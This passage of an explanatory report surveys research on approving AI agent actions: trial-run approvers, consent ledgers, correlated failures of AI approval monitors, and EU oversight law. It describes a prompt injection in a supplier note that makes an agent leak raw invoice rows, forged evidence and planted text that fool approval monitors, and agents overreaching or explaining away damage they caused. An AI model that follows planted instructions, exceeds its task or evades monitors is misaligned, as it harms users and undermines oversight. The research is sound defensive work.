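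People may not be keen to do it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 participants each wrote four standing rules, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent was working. For private data, "never" would have stopped every overreaching action without blocking anything the task needed, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the agent asked about overreaching actions, participants approved 133 of 199. But the rules covered broad categories such as spending or deleting, and participants wrote them without knowing which cases would come up, which is harder than saying what one wants from a particular cleanup.

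*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction and proposes a way for online services to check that an agent does only what its task implies. A general rule might cap an agent's payments at $500, but a user who asks it to pay $100 has not authorized $499. In tests that assumed the user's request was unambiguous, the proposed system blocked all 634 improper calls. For ambiguous requests, the paper suggests that the agent restate the task and wait for the user to confirm it. In the cleanup, the agent might say that it is about to delete everything from those tickets, including artifacts that belong to two colleagues. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, so there is some reason to hope they would notice that the deletion included their colleagues' artifacts.

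A limit that covers only part of the problem may not be enough. Yang and colleagues tested complete statements, but they cite another team that clarified only which environment the user meant. In that team's tests, agents still chose wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything. Users will also forget things, so it matters a lot whether the agent asks. In the July study, Ji, Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a clarifying question in 38% to 45% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in fewer than 2%. The surrounding software also made a difference, as the same OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs inside Codex and 11% inside OpenCode, another coding agent. The researchers suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask the user questions.

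## Showing the approver what an action will do

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove a project's build artifacts, which can be regenerated from source code, and then compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. What `make clean` deletes depends on instructions in a project file called a Makefile. It could delete only the `build` folder, or it could delete the source code and the version history needed to restore it.

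The request and the command are identical in both projects, so a human or AI approver who reads only those has no basis for answering differently. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair of projects to argue for approval by effect, in which the approver judges what a command does to the project at hand. In the outside test of three AI approvers, the main problem was that nobody had said whose files the agent could delete. Here it is obvious that a clean build should spare the source code, but the approver can't tell from the command whether it will.

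### A trial run before the decision

Caper, the approver that Wu, Chen and colleagues built, runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. The agent works in a container, a sandbox with its own files and, in this case, no network access. When the agent proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command there, and records the files it touches, the connections it attempts and the text it prints. The agent doesn't receive the text yet.

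Software then condenses the recording, typically about 62 kilobytes, into a report of about one kilobyte. The report lists lasting changes to files, attempted connections, printed output and any reads of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. It also shows which files a process had read before it printed something or tried to connect, so the approver can trace a leak to its source.

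A language model reads the report, the user's task, the conversation and the command, then allows or blocks the command. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the container as the command left it and passes the output to the agent, so the command runs only once. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

In one test the agent proposed `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, which looks like a routine check of the software a project depends on. The trial run showed the script reading `.env`, a file where programmers often keep passwords, and trying to contact outside servers, and Caper blocked it. The model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as without the report. The sandbox added half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one.

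### Dangerous tools and their harmless twins

Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first was 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which the obvious way to carry out a legitimate request does a specific harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. The second was 102 tasks they built themselves, in which the user asks the agent to run a project's own tool and the tool also secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these 102 tasks has a harmless version with the same request and command, in which the tool does only what it is supposed to do.

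With Caper, 6.7% of the SABER tasks ended in harm, compared with at least 14.8% for each of six existing systems. Of the hidden-harm tasks, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% for each of the other systems. Caper blocked the tool in one of the 102 harmless twins (1.0%). The table compares Caper with auto mode and no approver.

| Approver | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in hidden-harm tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
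|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with a substitute model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own software | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison inside Claude Code is the fairest one because the agent, the surrounding software and the approver's model stay the same. But the researchers replaced the Claude model that normally runs auto mode's classifier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agent wasn't a Claude model either. The product Anthropic ships might therefore have higher or lower failure rates than the 14.8% and 62.7% measured here.

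A better model could not have solved the hidden-harm tasks from the text alone, though. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 3.9% of the twins, and a stricter classifier would mostly have blocked more of both. Caper's own approver behaved roughly this way when the researchers took the report away from it. Harm rose to 17.6%, and the approver blocked 61.8% of the twins.

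The 1.0% false-block rate may not hold in ordinary projects. The twins' tools do one small, tidy thing, whereas a real installer may change thousands of files, some for reasons that look odd. On SABER, the agent completed 48.6% of tasks without harm when Caper was used, compared with 57.4% with no approver. It declined tasks or stopped to ask more often instead.

The approver also needs little understanding of what the user wants to judge the hidden-harm tasks. When it received only the command and the report, without the request or the conversation, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked no twins. Replacing a source file with "// removed" looks like damage whatever the user asked for. Deleting a colleague's old experiment files doesn't, so although Caper's report would list the deletions accurately, the approver would still have to know whether the user had permitted them.

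### Predicting effects instead of observing them

A simpler approach is to have a model read the project and predict what a command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues tried this with the same model. The model could follow a command into the scripts that the command called, but it couldn't read compiled programs.

| What the approver received | Harm in hidden-harm tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
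| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Prediction prevented at least as much harm as observation (the difference was four tasks), but it did not reduce false blocks. The approver blocked every harmless compiled program, presumably because predictions about unreadable files left it unsure.

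In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used predicted consequences to veto the actions of four models in digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the office work, all four models followed the rules better but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes and customers pay for). In the household tasks, the results were mixed, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of failures per action rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. Predictions were less reliable the further ahead they went. Some of the safety gain remained even when the researchers corrupted the predictions, so even a wrong warning may make an agent more careful.

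Zhao and colleagues also report a result that is more awkward for Caper. When they verified predictions in a sandbox before giving them to agents, violations still occurred later in the task. An accurate report on one action can't show harm that builds up over several.

### Who should judge the effects

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS before Caper. It is a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent gets a summary of what changed and can return to an earlier state. The user reviews the remaining changes at the end. In a test with 11 destructive tools, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in 8 cases. In the other 3, it found an innocent explanation for the damage. For example, when a deployment script deleted the source folder, the agent noted the deletion but took it for normal deployment behaviour.

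YoloFS, an existing system, left harm in 35.3% of the larger set of 102 tasks. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent should judge the effects before they become final.

This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The 35.3% counts changes that YoloFS was still holding for the user's review, so an attentive user could have rejected them. Caper's approver also ran on a different model from the agent's, and the choice of model matters a good deal. When the researchers gave Caper's report to a weaker approver, also separate from the agent, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm stayed high, at 33.3%, about as much as with YoloFS, where the agent judged itself.

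### Actions with no trial run

Caper can roll back only what happens inside the container. Restoring the snapshot doesn't undo a command that sends an email, makes a payment or changes a remote server, so the network is off during the trial run. If an agent wants to delete old branches on a shared server, the report would show a failed connection, not which branches would have been deleted. Caper also handles only shell commands. A malicious program could behave harmlessly until it was outside the sandbox, or spread its harm over several commands that each look harmless. Neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this.

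A company that controls the system an agent changes can instead check the changes just before they become final. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, which compares the lasting changes an operation has made with those somebody approved, and makes them final only if they match. On twelve business tasks, it rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and deliberate fault, and accepted every correct run. The researchers had written down the correct outcome of each task beforehand. In practice, somebody has to do that for every approval, and a user who asks an agent to "reconcile the invoices" may not know exactly which records should change.

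### The invoice that should have stayed behind

People who supervise agents want information that a command doesn't contain. The practitioners Salerno and colleagues studied cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which is designed to show human approvers on screen whether an action matches what they wanted.

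In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is harmful only because of what the agent did several steps earlier.

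The ledger records the agent's actions itself and never relies on the agent's account of them. When the agent writes a file, the ledger links it to everything the agent read to produce it, including material that didn't end up in the file. This errs on the side of caution, but it keeps sensitive origins in the record. When asked to approve an action, the user sees the original restriction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and a sentence explaining that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows". The user can open and check the events behind that sentence. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the user has to decide.

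### Eighty people and four prompts

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each used one of four prompts and judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
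| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The full log and the ledger contain the same information, so the difference in results between them measures the benefit of arranging it. After adjustment, the ledger did better by 7.9 percentage points, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whether they saw the log or the ledger. A single sentence may be too short to explain how one file came from another through a third.

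Decisions took about twice as long with the ledger as with the plain prompt, and people rated the work as considerably more demanding. They also refused 17 of 120 legitimate requests, compared with 10 with the plain prompt. These extra refusals matter more when unsafe requests are rare. If only 5 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people answered at the same rates, those using the ledger would stop one or two more unsafe requests than those using the plain prompt, but would wrongly refuse about 58 more legitimate ones. People probably wouldn't answer at the same rates, because half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and seeing unsafe requests that often keeps reviewers alert.

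The software behind the ledger can also block actions by itself. It compares the record with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and returned "violation" or "unknown" in 7 of 120 harmless cases. When it blocked both violations and unknowns, the number of runs in which one agent did something unauthorized fell from 52 of 120 to 6, while the number in which it finished legitimate work fell from 104 to 100. The agents were small models, and the test assumed a complete record of what they did. When part of the record was missing, the software caught only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps.

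A person who relies on the ledger can therefore be misled by its mistakes. If the software misses the link between `report.csv` and the invoice rows, the prompt will look as harmless as it did before, and the person will have more reason to trust it because the software appears to have checked. Hossain and colleagues propose a study in which some summaries are deliberately wrong, to find out whether people notice.

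### Running the wrong test

Letting reviewers see an action's effects doesn't help much if they look at the wrong ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers could run an agent's code on any input they liked, but they fixed only 28 of its 71 silent faults. Participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but in only 35 did a targeted check produce evidence that could expose the fault.

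One task was to add up each member's charges at a gym-like business, accounting for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge revealed this. To find the error, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. Many participants did something vaguer, such as asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, participants produced output that showed the error but misread it.

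After seeing how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 silent faults in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They checked no more often than before but chose their checks better. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but it suggests that a prompt could help by listing what remains untested, such as the fact that no check so far has included a refund. Caper's report wouldn't include this, because a mistaken refund rule damages no files and contacts no servers.

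### Comparing approvers on equal evidence

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. Both figures depend on the information each approver had. The volunteers in the ledger study refused 45% of unsafe requests with the plain prompt and 76% with the ledger, so changing the screen alone can greatly improve human performance. Caper showed inside Claude Code that AI approvers respond to evidence too.

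Because these effects are so large, the choice of which results to compare can decide whether people or models look better. People with the ledger refused 76% of unsafe requests, while auto mode with its substitute model blocked 4% of hidden dangers, which makes people look far better. But people with the plain prompt refused only 45%, while Caper blocked the harmful command in 84% of the same hidden-harm tasks that auto mode faced, which makes the model look better. Neither comparison is valid, because the people and the models were given different tasks. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would give people and models the same cases, with and without a report of effects, and count wrong refusals as well as misses.

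Poor prompts probably don't explain all of the testers' failures. Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous as written, so a tester who understood shell commands didn't need a trial run. Better evidence would help most with commands like `make clean`, whose danger isn't visible in the command itself. The experiment supports replacing prompts that show only commands, but it is much weaker evidence of how well people could review an agent's actions if they saw the consequences.

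Better prompts can help only to a point, because each review still takes time. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 needed approval. At 33 seconds each, a person using something like the ledger would spend more than six and a half hours reviewing them. Reviewing only the 7 the AI approver refused would take about four minutes, but the person would never see a dangerous action the AI approver had allowed.

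## When the approver shares the agent's model or evidence

In 2025, Anthropic let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius found suppliers, set prices and sold snacks and novelty items to staff. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling at a loss. Anthropic later gave it a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, to apply some pressure. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and to keep every margin at 50% or more. A person still had to approve purchases from suppliers, because Anthropic gave Claudius no means of paying.

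After Cash arrived as manager, discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the whole sale, whereas a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash.

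Some customers deserve a refund, so the 89% alone isn't strong evidence of a problem. A deal that both agents got wrong is stronger evidence. An engineer asked the shop to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Cash called the idea brilliant, and both Cash and Claudius were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

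Anthropic says Cash shared many of Claudius's weaknesses and blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. It also suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a second copy of the model would tend to approve the same requests as the first.

The experiment can't confirm this, because Anthropic doesn't report trying a manager built on a different model. During the same period, Anthropic also moved Claudius to newer models and improved its instructions, and employees grew tired of haggling. But the changes that Anthropic credits with the improvement fit the explanation. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times with research tools before quoting them. These changes gave it facts it had lacked, while the manager mostly gave it a second opinion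 from the same model. Anthropic had more success with a separate agent that designed merchandise, and thinks this was partly because the two agents had clearly separate roles. Codex also separates roles, since its reviewer's only job is to decide, but two agents with different jobs can still miss the same problems.

### What a second approver adds

When approvers share a model or a source of evidence, their failures may be correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this matters. They apply it to models that accept false claims, but it works equally well for approvers that miss dangerous actions. If two approvers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the dangers, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

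p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the overlap added by correlated errors. The table applies the formula to invented approvers.

| Miss rates of the two approvers | Correlation | Dangers missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.3 | 8.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.4 | 10.4% |
| 20% and 20% | 1 | 20.0% |
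| 20% and 10% | 0.4 | 6.8% |

If the two approvers' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the second still stops about half of what the first misses. Replacing the second approver with a model whose errors are less correlated (0.3) reduces the rate at which both miss by 1.6 percentage points. Replacing it with a more accurate model, which misses 10% instead of 20%, reduces that rate by 3.6 points even if the correlation stays at 0.4.

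### Approvers from different companies

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance, and found that the overlap grew as models became more capable. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so people have more reason to rely on them even as their remaining mistakes become more alike.

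Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers to hard questions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a Meta model's. But the Meta model did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

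By default, Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model and Codex's reviewer is an OpenAI model. If the same leniency applies to approvals, each product's default approver will tend to judge its own agent's actions reasonable. This is only a concern, because the evidence comes from grading exam answers, which is a different task.

Later measurements suggest that using an approver from another company helps less than one might hope. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. It reports that when GPT-4.1 and either of two of the Claude models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 70% of the time, roughly twice as often as chance would predict. The models were also fairly confident in these answers. The samples were tiny, at 14 or 15 shared failures each, and the overlap with the third Claude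 model could have been due to chance.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 gives about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2, the middle of the human range. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from other research, and a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

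The November 2026 study by Gorbett and colleagues is the most useful here because it measures how often two models accept the same false claim, as well as how correlated their errors are. The researchers gave true and false claims to 15 models with publicly available weights, from five families, and used simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

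Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A company choosing a second approver should therefore measure how often the two approvers fail together, and shouldn't assume that picking a different brand will prevent shared failures. Adding many approvers may also help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

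A human approver isn't necessarily independent either. Anthropic's paid testers tended to miss the same dangerous commands as auto mode's classifier. The testers didn't share a model with the classifier, but both had to judge largely from the text of the command.

### Three readers of one invoice

Shared evidence can undo the benefit of using different models. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, October 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to pay a supplier's invoice. Three strong models check the payment against the invoice e-mail. If someone has forged the e-mail and replaced the supplier's bank account with their own, the payment will match the invoice and all three models may approve it, providing no more assurance than a single approval.

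Now suppose one model reads the invoice, another reads the company's own record of the supplier, and the third reads the supplier's online portal. The forged invoice misleads only the first model, and the other two see that the account number is wrong. This check can work even if all three are copies of the same cheap model.

Zanolini doesn't claim that the principle is new. Companies have long applied it by comparing invoices with purchase orders and delivery records, and by confirming changes of bank details separately. But in the designs for AI approvers that he reviewed, every approver usually saw the same record of what the agent had done, though he found one exception.

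To measure the effect, he paired each of four small models, from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google, with each of the three sources, which made twelve approvers. All twelve also saw the user's request, the proposed payment and the agent's note justifying it. After a pilot, he wrote down his predictions and tested them on 6,560 new cases involving fictional suppliers. In most of these, an attacker was trying to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one refused.

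Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved worked through one of the sources, and it misled only the approvers that read that source. This is partly true by construction, since a document can't mislead an approver that never sees it. The more informative findings are that forged evidence misled approvers from all four model families, and that nothing the agent wrote in its justification reliably got a fraud approved. Approvers that read the same source tended to fail together (rank correlation 0.70), while sharing a model family had almost no correlation with failing together (0.01).

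The result was even stronger with larger models. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave identical verdicts in all 1,020 checks, so using all three as approvers would have added nothing over using one. Each was wrong only when someone had falsified the source it was reading. Zanolini had not registered predictions for these models and tested them with attacks designed for the small ones, so a determined attacker might still be able to make them disagree.

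These findings differ from those of Goel and colleagues because the tasks differ. Exam questions expose gaps in knowledge or reasoning that models can share. Any competent model can easily compare an account number with an invoice, so the remaining uncertainty is whether the invoice is genuine.

### When a perfect rule is possible

An attacker may also want an approver to refuse correct payments, for instance to cut off a rival supplier. In Zanolini's tests, text planted in the agent's justification made many of the small models refuse correct payments, whichever source they were reading. Mistral's model refused at least half of the targeted payments under all 38 attacks aimed at one or two model families, and Alibaba's did so under 17. The planted text, which Zanolini had prepared for the small models, did not affect Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. When he hid the justification from the small models,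 the attacks almost stopped working, which supports Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's explanations from its classifier.

Zanolini then asks when a company can have a rule that allows no fraudulent payment and blocks no correct one. The answer depends on two lists. The first contains every group of approvers that a single attack can get to approve a fraud, and the second contains every group that a single attack can get to refuse a correct payment. A perfect rule exists only if, whichever group is taken from each list, at least one approver is in neither group.

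To see why, suppose two groups do include everyone. An attacker makes the second group refuse a correct payment, so the only approvals come from members of the first group. A fraudulent payment could have received exactly the same approvals. If the rule pays on those approvals, it will also pay the fraud, and if it doesn't, it will block the correct payment.

If a company's three payment approvers use separate sources and an attacker can forge only one source, a fraudulent payment can get at most one approval. If the attacker can also make only one approver refuse a correct payment, that payment still gets two approvals, so requiring two approvals allows every correct payment and blocks every fraud. If the attacker can make two approvers refuse, a correct payment may get only one approval, the same as a fraud, and no rule can distinguish them. If all three approvers rely on the same invoice,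 an attacker who forges it gets all three approvals for a fraud, so the company has no safe way to pay anyone.

This guarantee covers only the attacks on the lists. The company has to compile the lists by testing its approvers, and someone may find a new attack at any time.

### Counting sources instead of votes

Zanolini proposes a rule: pay when the approvers who say yes have together read at least two independent sources. He compared it with rules that count votes. He chose each rule's settings on one set of attacks and tested the rule on others.

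| Rule | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---|
| Approvals from two sources | 0.9% |
| Best vote-counting rule (weights approvers by past accuracy) | 7.4% |
| Best fixed number of approvals | 33.2% |
| Simple majority | 57.1% |

The first two rules were equally safe, and each let through about 0.1% of fraudulent payments. Vote counting does badly because it needs a high threshold to be safe. Four approvers read each source, so one forgery can produce four approvals, and the threshold has to be at least five. But some attacks made eight to ten of the twelve approvers refuse correct payments, which left only two to four approvals, fewer than the five required. The two-source rule can still accept these payments if the approvals come from readers of different sources.

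Most of the payments in the test were under attack, so a company shouldn't expect these rates in an ordinary week. The advantage also depends on which attacks the vote-counting rule has been tuned against. When Zanolini excluded the attacks aimed at one model family at a time from the tuning and then tested on them, the two-source rule still blocked fewer correct payments, but by only 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points. In three of the four cases, the difference was smaller than the 5 points he had set in advance as meaningful.

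When a payment needs only two approvals and one source is forged, a single chance error by an approver reading another source is also enough to release the money. A stricter version of the rule stopped these payments but blocked 13.2% of correct ones.

The two-source rule also helps when one approver is unusually cautious. Opus 5.5 refused 30% of correct payments when a harmless line in the evidence looked like a sign of tampering, while three other large models refused none. A company that required every approver to agree would block all of those payments, but under the two-source rule, approvers who read the other records can still approve them.

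### The attack that left one source

Zanolini had also predicted that his twelve approvers would meet the condition for a perfect rule, but they did not. One attack made ten of them refuse correct payments, and the two that still approved were both reading the invoice. A forged invoice could have produced the same two approvals for a fraudulent payment. No rule for combining those twelve approvers withstands every attack he measured, and he reports this as a negative result, as he had committed to do in advance.

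He had also planned a test with a thirteenth approver, a rule engine, which is a fixed program that compares the payment details with the company's record of the supplier. It doesn't interpret prose, so planted text can't affect its decision. Under the attack that had defeated the twelve models, the engine still approved the correct payments, which supplied the missing second source. The condition for a perfect rule now held for every measured attack, and the two-source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote-counting rule. The engine adds less to an ordinary vote, because the misled models can outnumber it.

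A forged supplier record would mislead the engine, as it would any other reader. If an attacker forged one record and also persuaded every model, a company would need three engines with three independent records to keep paying correct invoices. Zanolini concedes that if every source were a structured record, three such engines would make the AI approvers unnecessary on a task like this one. Models are useful when someone has to find the amount in an e-mail, or when the action is a message, a contract clause or a code change, which has no fields to compare.

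Records that look separate may also have a common origin. If the accounting system copies bank details from incoming invoices, the false details on a forged invoice will end up in the accounting system too, and the two-source rule will count one forgery as two confirmations. A company has to know where its records come from before counting them as separate sources.

With coding agents, the approver can sometimes get evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. Claude Code's own check for unsaved changes and Caper's trial runs both provide it.

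Usually the only evidence of what the user meant is what the user wrote, so ten approvers that read "clean up old branches" would all rely on the same evidence. Zanolini's study doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the request is legitimate and checks whether the payment matches the request and the records. In the outside test of three AI approvers, most of the out-of-scope actions broke rules that nobody had stated. Additional approvers would have had to guess those rules from the same request, and any agreement among them would have looked more reassuring than it was. To get a second source, the system would have to ask the user or find a written policy.

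### Judgements with no record to check

Zanolini didn't test approvals that call for judgement, such as whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful or whether a research idea deserves a month of someone's time. An account number is either right or wrong, but competent approvers may disagree about these decisions, so he expects his results to carry over to them less clearly.

Baig, Joren and Benton tested one such judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026). They published 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. Nearly all the other models scored close enough to 50% for chance to explain their results, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do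 very well on other kinds of work. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank the models reliably. But a model that judged as well as the experts would still be unlikely to score 60%.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions. Better instructions or a different test format might therefore close some of the gap.

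The human standard is weaker than the 77% suggests. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals. At first, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement reached 68% on the judgements they were strongly confident in. It rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score. The 77% therefore describes how well people do on cases that one expert found clear. A commenter on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web, so neither had a fair chance to form a considered opinion.

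The way Baig and colleagues measured agreement is also a good example of how to keep human approvers independent. People who have just talked to each other tend to agree, whether or not they are right, so the researchers compared each person's revised scores with those of the other pair, who had rated the same proposals but hadn't taken part in that discussion. Confident judgements moved closer to the other pair's, which suggests that discussion corrected some mistakes, such as misreading a proposal. Agreement didn't improve across all judgements, including the less confident ones.

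Models may do much better at research decisions when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, while a separate agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempt with less than half the computing time, although the uncertainty is wide (the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient). A model that chooses a poor experiment in this setting can learn from the result and choose a better one next, whereas in TASTE it had only the text of the proposals.

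An approver has to decide before the action runs, usually without a way to test the result. For example, no trial run can show how sending a message or doing a month of research would turn out.

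## What European law and financial regulators require of a human overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The Act divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers must design a high-risk system so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

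The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, lists five things the system must enable these people to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
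- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Article 14 requires human approval before an action only for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

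The rule requires separate people but allows them to rely on the same evidence. Two officers who check the same blurred photograph could make the same mistake, as AI approvers did when they read the same forged invoice.

Since lawmakers required prior confirmation for one kind of system, they probably didn't mean to require it for all the others. A human on the loop may therefore be enough for most high-risk agents.

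### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A junior employee who isn't allowed to overrule the agent would not qualify. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't limit how many decisions one person may oversee.

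*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that these duties are too light. Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers how to carry it out, but according to the paper, no provision clearly requires deployers to do so. The gap may be narrower than the paper suggests. Deployers have to follow the instructions for use. Article 26 also implies that they will implement the oversight measures the provider indicates, and leaves them free only to organize the work, so a company that ignored those measures would have a hard time defending itself.

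Their objection to Article 14 itself is harder to answer. People can intervene only if they can follow what the agent is doing as it happens, and a stop button helps only if there is a safe state to stop in. An agent that has already emailed a thousand customers or wiped a disk has no such state. A provider could solve this by making irreversible actions wait for a person's approval, but that would bring back the permission prompt for the actions where a careless answer does the most damage.

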